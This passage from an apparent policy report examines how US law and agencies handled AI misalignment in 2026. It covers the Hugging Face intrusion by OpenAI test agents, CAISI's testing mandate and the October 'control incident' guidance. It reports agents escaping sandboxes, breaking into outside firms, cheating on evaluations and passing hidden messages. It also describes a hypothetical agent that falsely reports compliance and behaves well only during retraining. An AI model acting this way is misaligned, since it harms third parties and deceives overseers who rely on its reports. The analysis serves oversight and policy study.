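The developer of a qualifying model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out reading this as a compulsory licence. It names NIST only as a body to consult, through the Secretary of Commerce, and does not mention CAISI.

Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model had included three examples of danger, one of which was the evasion of human control, whereas a "covered frontier model" is defined only by its skill at hacking. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a shift from safety, in the sense of aligning AI with human values, to security against outside threats. It also noted that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

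### A model that hacks badly and resists correction

Suppose a company builds an agent to handle purchasing for a hospital chain. The agent is poor at finding flaws in software, but it resists correction. When staff tell it to drop a supplier, it reports that it has done so but keeps ordering from that supplier through an account it is allowed to use. When the company retrains it, it behaves well during training, then goes back to the old supplier.

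No part of the order covers this agent. It would score low on the classified benchmark, so the director of the NSA would have no ground for designating it, and without a designation the 30 days of government access don't apply. The Treasury's clearinghouse deals with software flaws, and the agent has exploited none. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but nobody has done that here.

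CAISI could examine an American company's agent if the company agreed, because the centre's list of risks is open-ended. If a Chinese company had built the same agent, the duty to look for covert behaviour would plausibly apply. If a military or intelligence agency wanted to adopt it, Trump's memorandum of June 2026, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, would require the system to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". These rules leave the widest gap for an American product on the civilian market.

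How much this matters depends on how strongly different skills are correlated. A model capable enough to cause a severe loss of control would probably also be good at hacking, in which case the order would cover it. Officials would then have access to the right model, but the benchmark would only measure what it can break into. They would have to think of testing separately whether it accepts correction.

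### The August deadline and the export controls

The benchmark and the framework were due by 1 August 2026. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that officials had completed the framework, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The next day officials went through it with companies at the White House, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the officials had no plans to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that the public still did not know the covered models, the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that nothing had changed.

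The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese account of the meeting for the business news service Yicai. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so the framework may not yet have been complete. The White House had put no single department or official in charge. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, led the work with the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce.

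The text is secret, so it could contain tests of misaligned behaviour, although Trump's order doesn't call for any. Officials had a reason to add some, because by the time of the meeting OpenAI and Anthropic had both confirmed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

In mid-June, about two weeks after Trump had ruled out compulsory licensing under the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used a much stronger tool, an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take two top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. At the end of the month, OpenAI complied with a government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET, called the result "soft compliance", a voluntary scheme that a company can't really refuse once the White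 House sees a danger to national security.

Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on these decisions, although officials had briefed Fall on the capabilities of Anthropic's technology and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. Transformer attributed the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

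The episode shows that the Commerce Department can stop an American company from offering a model, at least temporarily. It is less clear whether the department would do this over misalignment. The Congressional Research Service describes the suspended model as having advanced cyber capabilities, and five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for the legal and technical basis for the suspension.

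On 29 September, the day of the renaming order, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. The companies promised independent audits and "robust internal controls". Duball described the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment comes closer to addressing unintended failure than anything in the June order, but it makes the companies responsible for such failure. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies comply.

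### What the centre tests

The centre's programme in March 2026 closely matched its mandate. According to NIST's slides, it tested models for general abilities, such as mathematics and software engineering, and for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. It quickly published evaluations of Chinese models as they appeared. It also led a task force on AI and national security with the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War (a secondary name for the Department of Defense), the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Under agreements with three frontier developers, its staff could test models before and after release and try to break their safeguards.

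Much of the centre's work on agents concerned hijacking through prompt injection. It built an imitation office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files and measured how easily such attacks worked. It then automated the search for attacks, using a program that keeps improving the ones that come closest to success. This research assumes a hostile outsider, but the remedies can also help with accidents, because limits on what an agent may access still apply when the agent goes wrong by itself. NIST also asked the public about agent security, including how to constrain and monitor an agent's access, and about 400 people and organisations responded.

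The strongest evidence that the centre studies misalignment is its published research on how agents try to cheat on standard evaluations to raise their scores. NIST still features the article, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, on the centre's main page. An agent that searches for the answer key, like the one in the hard case, is misaligned because its developers wanted it to solve the problem.

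The centre had a practical reason to study cheating by AI agents, because cheating invalidates any test, including one for cyber or chemical capability. The research belongs to measurement science, NIST's traditional field, and NIST listed it under securing agent systems. Evaluators need to detect and prevent cheating to get valid scores. Someone responsible for misalignment would also investigate what the same agent does when nobody is scoring it, but the centre has no instruction to do that.

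CAISI does have people who could do this work. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer rates its technical staff among the best in Washington. Yet in their published accounts of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported some privately, since its agreements provide for confidential sharing.

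Outsiders have had less information since June 2026, when the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, as Transformer reported. Congress began asking about this in August. The halt was either partial or temporary, because the centre's NIST publication list includes assessments of two Chinese models that came out in June and August, as well as joint work with the UK institute. The October 2026 guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing models goes well beyond the risks listed in the mandate.

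The centre's next document returned to uplift, which is what AI adds to people's own abilities. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft, which the centre released on 24 November for comment until 22 February 2027. A typical uplift study gives the same task to two groups, only one of which has the model, and compares the results. This is a good way to find out whether a chatbot helps novices make a weapon, but it can't detect an agent acting on its own, because a person always chooses the task.

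### The five questions

| Question | Centre's current mandate | AI Action Plan | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Silent on unintended failure; deception only in adversaries' systems | Security threats to evaluate; control as a research subject | Silent; cyber capability only |
| Responsible body | None for misalignment, though the centre may study it | The centre among others, as a recommendation | NSA for designating models; none for accidents |
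| Money | About $15 million for everything | None attached | Existing budgets |
| Measurement | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities; hijacking and cheating by agents | Evaluations for national security | Classified cyber benchmark |
| Incident reporting | No duty; guidance since October 2026 | A proposed network for reporting AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure | Voluntary sharing of software flaws |

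These lists mostly omit accidents rather than group them with misuse, so they test the claim about grouping only indirectly. They are better evidence about whether lists matter at all. In 2024 the institute had a duty to test for autonomy. By March 2026 its successor's published programme covered the three dangers still on the list but not autonomy, which had been removed. This is consistent with the idea that officials test what their mandate names. But the administration that rewrote the list also distrusted AI safety as a whole, and it might have discouraged tests for autonomy even under the old wording.

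The research on cheating shows that leaving misalignment off the list doesn't stop all work on it. The centre's staff studied cheating because it interfered with the tests they had been told to run. Work that starts this way depends heavily on who is on the staff, and by November 2026 the centre had lost some of its people and still had no permanent director.

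## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: an accident reported as a crime

In July 2026, AI agents cheated on an OpenAI test by leaving the test environment and breaking into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face had no way of knowing that another company's accident had caused the intrusion, so it reported a crime, as victims of break-ins normally do.

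### From the first signs to the admission

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI explained in its technical report of 26 August that it ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off some safeguards so that the scores would show the models' full ability. Agents running on an internal research model did most of the damage, and others running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, joined in. Together with a shorter company account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the victim's own statement, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the report gives this sequence:

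| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | During training, agents begin leaving one another messages and reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team sees some of this in late May |
| 27 June | An alert leads back to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff, who advise that the run need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Agents overload an internal service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing | OpenAI's security staff, who tell the software's maker about a flaw |
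| 8 to 10 July | Agents get out onto the internet again | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement | The public, though not the source |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI points to agents attacking its own network | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two cases and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
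| 21 July | OpenAI admits its part | The public |

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. In its statement of 16 July, the company wrote that it did not know which model had powered the attackers' agents, but that it could have been either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model without safeguards. In both cases, an attacker would have chosen the model, and the company did not mention the possibility of a laboratory accident.

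OpenAI also did not know that its agents were involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried that the intrusion had affected its data. (Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) put the first contact at around 20 July.) According to one of Reuters' sources, Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI told it about the agents' role.

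The OpenAI leaders who handled the outage of early July also misclassified the problem, treating it as a security matter. Their staff blocked the known route, removed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the agents' messages. OpenAI concedes that these leaders did not know about the messages or understand what they meant, although a team had seen some of the activity in May. The repair did not address why the agents were looking for holes, and they were back on the internet a day after testing resumed.

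### Anthropic, Google, Meta and the wider pattern

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported that the company had gone through more than 141,000 test runs. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reported that the earliest case occurred in April and that Anthropic warned the three organisations on 27 July. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the US firm Ballard Spahr, stated that two of the three had not noticed anything.

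The two companies' accidents had different causes. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left test environments connected to the internet, although the models' instructions ruled this out. The models then mistook real systems for part of the exercise, which is closer to a badly built test than to misalignment. At OpenAI, some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task but continued anyway, while a few others refused.

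The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes Anthropic's case to a malfunction, whereas the same sort of event was recorded elsewhere as a crime. The OECD text is an entry in an incident monitor and doesn't represent the organisation's official views.

More disclosures followed:

- On 28 July, Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. OpenAI counted four outside accounts on four services in the Hugging Face incident.
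- On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported two unsanctioned actions by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, both involving real accounts or services outside its tests. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Representative Casar, cites the case.
- In September researchers found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it, and called it misalignment, according to Fortune (2026).
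- By 2 October, Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, was counting Google and Meta among the companies whose models had carried out such hacks, and described them as "seemingly routine".

### Which public bodies acted

The FBI was the first to receive the report and has not disclosed what it did with it. It declined to comment to Reuters, which could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had by then said that the company saw no malicious intent by OpenAI.

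State attorneys general responded next, using consumer law. On 3 August fifteen of them, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve eleven kinds of records, protect whistleblowers and stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could show that it had such tests under control (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They argued that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, including the consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes that many of them enforce. Three weeks later Alabama's attorney general, one of the fifteen, announced a subpoena for documents to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

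A law against deceptive trade practices is an odd fit for this case, because it protects people from misleading sellers and the research model behind most of the intrusion was never for sale. Alabama's theory is that OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe may itself breach consumer law.

In Congress, the request came from several directions at once:

- On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity jointly asked for a briefing, in a letter that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published. They were troubled both that the models had overcome their controls and that OpenAI had failed to notice.
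- Representative Greg Casar asked for the agents' logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to material it had already made public, and Casar called the answer insufficient in a second letter from the Office of Representative Casar.
- On 9 September Senator Blumenthal sent seven questions, with answers due on 24 September. The letter, from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), described the break-ins as something that "could be considered a federal crime".
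- On the same day Senator Hawley opened an inquiry as chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, with sixteen questions due by 1 October, as the Deccan Chronicle reported.

A cybersecurity panel and a disaster-management panel were therefore examining the same event. Neither had an obviously better claim to it, because no law had assigned such accidents to anyone.

The federal agencies with the most relevant expertise had few powers. In its June 2026 order, the White House had directed CISA towards federal systems and local infrastructure, not AI firms. The Treasury's clearinghouse could have helped to get the software flaws repaired, but repairs would only have closed the agents' way out, without addressing the agents that looked for it. The order's early-access scheme did not help, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model. NIST's testing centre needed OpenAI's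 consent to examine the model, and did not issue guidance on such incidents until October.

The administration did have informal leverage. Axios reported in late July that OpenAI was seeking the government's approval to release its most powerful model. Senate Democrats used the intrusion to argue for federal oversight in a letter to the administration, insisting that Washington "cannot be passive", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Blumenthal's letter, OpenAI itself described the new model as "less monitorable", which would make a repeat of the intrusion harder to investigate.

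### Who investigated the cause

OpenAI investigated itself. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) promised a review overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied why the models had behaved as they did.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. That period begins on the day testing resumed, so it leaves out the messages in May, the alert in June and the outage in early July. Those earlier events would show whether staff had enough warning to prevent the break-in. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused the researchers anything they requested, and whether they had seen the logs for the whole operation.

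OpenAI still published substantial findings about the cause. Before the incident, none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and they tried riskier things the longer they spent on a task. Most already had the required answer, but they had read the test's published code and inferred that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. OpenAI also found that this kind of complex cheating had become more common during earlier training, where the agents had earned rewards for it.

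This account attributes the agents' behaviour to impossible tasks and misplaced rewards, so the remedies lie in training. OpenAI has since built a test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the commercial ChatGPT. The test measures misaligned behaviour directly, but OpenAI designed it, ran it and chose what to report.

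Alabama demanded the evidence under a trade practices statute. The FBI and federal prosecutors can obtain records in a criminal investigation, if there is one. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but the letters from Congress asked for voluntary answers, and Casar's experience shows how little a company has to hand over in reply. In its account of its initial response, OpenAI names lawyers, consultants, researchers and the affected firms, but no public body. A spokesperson did say that the company would share its technical report with relevant government authorities, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*.

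### Did anyone commit a crime under US law?

At a Senate hearing in late September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published reports. In his view, the result would read like an indictment that contains the defendant's own confession. The substitution shows how serious the acts were. It also shows the legal difficulty, because it adds a person who intended the acts, which is the one thing missing from the real case.

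The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime, among other things, to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information. The agents used other people's credentials and copied private code, so everything except intent is easy to establish. Johnson cites Justice Department policy that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. OpenAI did not link its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had stopped them.

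Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from a US law firm, covers three situations. If a user tells an agent to hack somebody, the user is guilty and the agent is a tool. If a user gives a vague order to an agent with known hacking skills, a court may have to decide whether the break-in was foreseeable enough that the user acted knowingly. If neither the developer nor the operator anticipated what the agent did, criminal intent is hardest to prove.

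The Hugging Face case falls somewhere between the second and the third. The testers told the agents to exploit software, but only the software in the evaluation. The developers who trained the models unintentionally rewarded cheating. On the published facts, neither group intended to enter Hugging Face, so nobody seems to meet the test. In Anthropic's case, the models were working in or with another organisation's test environment, so a third group may also have been careless, but it had no evident wish to break in anywhere.

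Cohen and colleagues think the existing statute may still be enough. They cite a clause on recklessness, arguing that a company which turns off safeguards and leaves a highly capable model with some route to the internet could be disregarding a known risk. But the clause, as they quote it, applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then recklessly causes damage. It doesn't require intent to cause damage, but it still requires intent to gain access, which is missing here.

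Their best precedent has the same weakness. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who wrote a self-replicating program, or worm, that spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. The case shows that a programmer can be liable even when the program acts alone. But Morris had built the worm to enter other people's computers, even if it did more damage than he planned, whereas OpenAI had built a sandbox to keep its agents in, however badly it worked.

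Two other arguments are stronger, and both depend on what a company already knew. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. Alston & Bird add that their third situation assumes no similar past incidents, and that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis. They wrote this on 30 July, four weeks before OpenAI disclosed the warnings of May and June. Still, those warnings concerned agents reaching the internet and tampering with OpenAI's own network, and missing a warning falls well short of deliberately avoiding the facts. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company could plead ignorance, because after a second, third or fourth case the industry knows what its agents can do.

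Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would not bring a CFAA charge for these hacks under the present statute. Bailey also doubted that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to apply equally to all technologies. For the July 2026 intrusion, Bailey's reading seems sounder than Kajunju's. Kajunju's argument may well succeed in a later case, especially if a company repeats a test that has already gone wrong.

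Civil law is more flexible. Alston & Bird describe Amazon's suit to stop the AI company Perplexity's browser agent from entering customers' accounts after Amazon had withdrawn permission. A court found that Amazon was likely to win on some claims and ordered a halt, though the order is on hold during an appeal. California has also enacted a law that generally stops defendants from escaping civil liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously. By the end of September OpenAI faced a civil suit over the intrusion. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the suit's central claim that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI called the suit meritless. Victims can also sue under the CFAA itself, but only for loss caused by a violation of the Act, so the question of intent arises there too.

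### The June order's section on criminals

Seven weeks before OpenAI's admission, Trump directed the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the law against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The directive, in Section 4 of the June 2026 order ("Protection Against Criminal Actors"), covers the CFAA and the statutes on identity fraud and wire fraud.

Cohen and colleagues think this exposes companies that test agents with reduced safeguards to a higher risk of prosecution. It may, if a prosecutor already has a case. But an executive order can't change the elements of a crime, and the section is written for cases where a person uses AI as an instrument. It refers to using agents to obtain data that someone then uses "for a criminal or unlawful purpose". The agents at OpenAI sought data to pass a test. So the only part of the order about AI systems entering other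 people's computers covers misuse well but barely covers accidents.

### The position in Britain

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to much the same result. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, examines whether comparable conduct would be an offence in the United Kingdom. Section 1 of the Act applies only if a person intends to secure unauthorised access, and OpenAI's staff do not appear to have intended that. Section 3 covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but only if the person knows that the act is unauthorised, and a developer who believes the sandbox is sealed does not know this.

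Mishcon de Reya therefore see a possible gap in the law, and ask whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm to other people's computers. Like Kajunju, they expect the next company to find it harder to plead ignorance. Such an offence would avoid the problem of intent, because the crime would be the careless release rather than the break-in. It would also need a standard of care for testing dangerous models, since a court can't call a developer negligent without some idea of what a careful one would have done.

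### An accident in a channel built for crime

Hugging Face reasonably called the FBI. On 16 July it did not know who the intruder was, and even a well-drafted threat list would not have helped it recognise the intruder as someone's test. But within days OpenAI itself identified the source, after an alert about its own network, and there was then no obvious criminal suspect.

The channel also depends on the victim noticing. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, so they had nothing to report. The best opportunity to prevent the intrusion was in May and June, but OpenAI's agents were then mostly breaking OpenAI's own rules, and a company doesn't usually call the police about its own software. Publicity brought many of the other cases to light. OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic's search, and press reports forced disclosure of the German website case.

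The lack of a responsible agency mattered most on 20 July, when OpenAI knew that its models had caused the break-in and the matter stopped looking like an ordinary crime. Whether state law required a report is a separate question, but no federal agency at the time had the duty to receive one, the power to examine the training runs and the staff to understand them. Researchers at METR and Redwood came closest to doing that work, and OpenAI decided which week they could see. Members of Congress have since proposed bills to name a federal body.

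## The federal guidance of October 2026: defining an incident nobody instructed

Three months after the Hugging Face intrusion, the US government had begun calling such an event an "SI control incident". The term comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. CAISSI, the testing centre inside NIST, wrote them with CISA and the Super Intelligence Security Center of the National Security Agency (NSA).

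The guidance came out on 16 October, after a summer in which agents from several companies escaped from tests. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for test environments. Johnson also reported that many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened that summer.

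### What counts as a control incident

In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". These are limits the operator has set to define the agent's task or to keep it under human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A control incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

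Many accidents fall outside this definition. The Arkansas software that miscalculated hours of home care did a great deal of harm, but its errors were not a control incident because it was not an agent and broke no limit. A control incident needn't harm anyone. It also requires much less than loss of control, because an agent that breaks a rule has caused a control incident even if engineers shut it down a minute later.

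The low threshold affects how early an event counts as a control incident. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in May, weeks before they entered Hugging Face. If that was "significant", OpenAI already had a control incident in May, when there was no outside victim to discover it.

The word "implicit" closes a loophole. If only written rules counted, a company could avoid having its agent's actions classed as incidents by writing few rules, and nobody can list everything an agent must not do. But implicit limits can be disputed after the event, when the company that ran the agent has an interest in deciding that it never ruled the action out.

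In a footnote, the agencies compare the new term with the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident. A control incident originates in the AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident is one in which a computer or its data is the target. One event can be both. But the legal definition doesn't always require a target. Its first half concerns danger to information or a computer system, and its second half covers any violation of security or acceptable-use policies. An agent that breaks its operator's security rules could therefore meet both definitions without attacking anything.

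### Five cases

| Case | Who directed the action | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a web page | The attacker | No | Yes |
| A model acts on a backdoor that someone planted in it | Whoever planted it | No | Yes |
| A purchasing agent keeps paying a supplier that staff told it to drop | Nobody | Yes | Perhaps, if it broke a security or acceptable-use policy |
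| An agent under test breaks into another firm unprompted | Nobody | Yes | Yes, at the other firm |
| Engineers stop an agent that is about to leave its test environment | Nobody | No, a near-miss | Possibly, if the danger was imminent |

The agencies classify the behavior of hijacked agents and backdoored models as instructed, so they don't treat it as the "primary cause" of a control incident. The word "primary" leaves room for mixed cases. For example, hidden text might tell an agent to send out one file, and the agent might also delete the activity logs, which nobody asked it to do. The attacker is responsible for the theft, but the deletion appears uninstructed.

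The exclusion also covers only models that somebody backdoored intentionally. If a model had picked up a similar hidden trigger by accident during training, its actions would be uninstructed. The two would look the same from outside, and an investigator would have to study the training data to tell them apart. Finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, according to *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), slides from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies. But a company has to decide on the first day whom to call, when it may not yet know whether it has suffered an attack or an accident.

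The October definition covers the purchasing agent, which fell outside Trump's order of June 2026 because the agent had little hacking ability. The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident outside computing, along with moving physical machinery and contacting outsiders without permission.

When an agent breaks into another firm, the developer has a control incident and the victim has a cybersecurity incident, and each may report only its own. The definition is harder to apply when the agent's task was to attack something. In its misconfigured tests, Anthropic had directed an attack, but not on the organisations its models entered. The agencies would probably count this as a control incident, because their examples include an agent "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error". A company could still argue that its agent did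 what it was told and that the engineers got the address wrong.

A near-miss is an event that carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one. This definition could be very broad. An open network connection that no agent had yet used might qualify, and few companies would want to write up every such connection they found.

When NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 20 October, its press release described control incidents differently, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". This wording covers an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden text, because the user did not intend the result, but the guidance excludes such hijacked agents. The wording would also leave out some internal escapes that the guidance includes, because it requires real-world impact. Companies that rely on the press release could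 easily report the wrong incidents.

### Accidents in a security document

The definition separates accidents from attacks, but almost everything around it is about cybersecurity. The agencies labelled the guidance "Joint Cybersecurity Information" and tied individual practices to controls in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a standard catalogue of security measures. NSA recommends the guidance especially to people who defend networks or protect military and intelligence systems. The harms in its press release are agents getting around network restrictions, moving sensitive data, or exploiting software flaws. The release doesn't mention payments or machinery.

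The NSA's centre sits within the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which also offers services to defence contractors. In May 2025, under its earlier name, AISC, the centre issued joint guidance on securing AI data. It contributes knowledge of attackers and contacts with the firms they target. The October guidance gives the centre no new power over AI developers. The NSA's stronger role is still designating models, which the June order assigned to it.

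Treating control incidents this way makes practical sense because big companies already have security teams that watch systems, preserve evidence and rehearse for emergencies. A team that uses NIST's framework can add the new practices to its existing routine, which is quicker than building a separate office for misbehaving agents. Many of the methods work regardless of the intruder's motives. The agencies also advise companies to bring in independent auditors and give affected outsiders a way to report control incidents.

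CISA has worked with AI companies on incident response before. Its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes two practice emergencies, the second of which tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. Those exercises dealt with security incidents, but the contacts CISA made would be just as useful after an accident.

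It is less certain that CISA has enough staff. In September, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency had still not filled those posts. A few weeks later, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had no part in the government's latest AI security project.

The security approach is weakest when the cause lies in training. The guidance lists only one practice for the recovery stage, which is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. A company could do this thoroughly and still return an agent that had learned to cheat to work under stronger containment, much as OpenAI did in early July. Another practice, collecting and analysing evidence, might lead a careful investigator back to the training runs. But a security team would need help from the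 people who trained the model, who may not want to re-examine their own work.

Harm outside computing is also likely to go to the wrong department. Someone in the hospital's accounts department would be the first to notice the purchasing agent's puzzling payments, but would have no reason to read a cybersecurity information sheet. The accountants may therefore never learn that the footnote has a correct label for the event.

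### From the May workshop to the October definition

The same centre had sorted incidents differently five months earlier. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incident management, a task it had received from the AI Action Plan. NIST announced the subject as a new class of incidents in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk". Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, opened the day for NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the testing centre with two proposed categories:

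- **AI under attack**, where the AI system is the object. Examples include prompt injection, stolen models and poisoned training data.
- **Misuse or malfunction**, where the AI system is the subject and causes harm in some other way. Examples include a criminal who gets a model's help with a bioweapon, but also hallucinations, flattery that feeds a user's delusions, and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by means its designers did not want.

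This list grouped a terrorist's chatbot with an agent that cheats on a test, because in both cases the AI system is the source of the harm rather than its target. The October definition keeps that distinction but also requires that nobody instructed the action. It therefore excludes the terrorist's chatbot but still covers the cheating agent, provided that the agent breaks its operator's limits.

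In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, another speaker, Nelson (2026), considered how NIST might update its standard guide to cyber incidents. In Nelson's list, an AI system can be a victim, a deceiver or a "force-multiplier". The deceiver and the force-multiplier each serve either an attacker or a defender, so the list has no place for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which served neither.

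Brennen told the workshop that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 had not involved an attacker. The sample predates today's agents and counts trivial errors and disasters equally, so it can't show which kind of incident is more dangerous. But it suggests that a response system designed only for attacks would not have covered most incidents.

One centre was involved in both the May workshop and the October guidance, so comparing them helps show how such lists change. In May, accidents shared a category with misuse. The summer's escapes then became public, and by October accidents involving agents had their own definition. This sequence suggests that incidents changed the list, rather than the list changing what officials noticed. The comparison is imperfect because the October guidance covers only agents, while the workshop dealt with AI in general, and because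 two other agencies helped write the guidance.

NIST's wider programme still groups accidents with misuse. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced the workshop report, IR 8621. The bulletin lists harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" together, next to attacks on AI systems. Even with this grouping, the plans had included accidents. Raunak and Cihon had proposed two streams of work, one to update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI and the other to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction. Whoever worked on the second stream would have had to deal with accidents as well as bioweapons and state-backed hackers.

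Responsibility was one of the main subjects of the workshop, in which more than 400 people took part. Two months before the intrusion, a Hugging Face employee sat on a workshop panel about who should do what when an AI agent causes an incident. Responsibility is difficult to assign because one company may train a model, another may build it into an agent, and a customer may then give the agent a task. A failure can come from any of them or from the way their work fits together.

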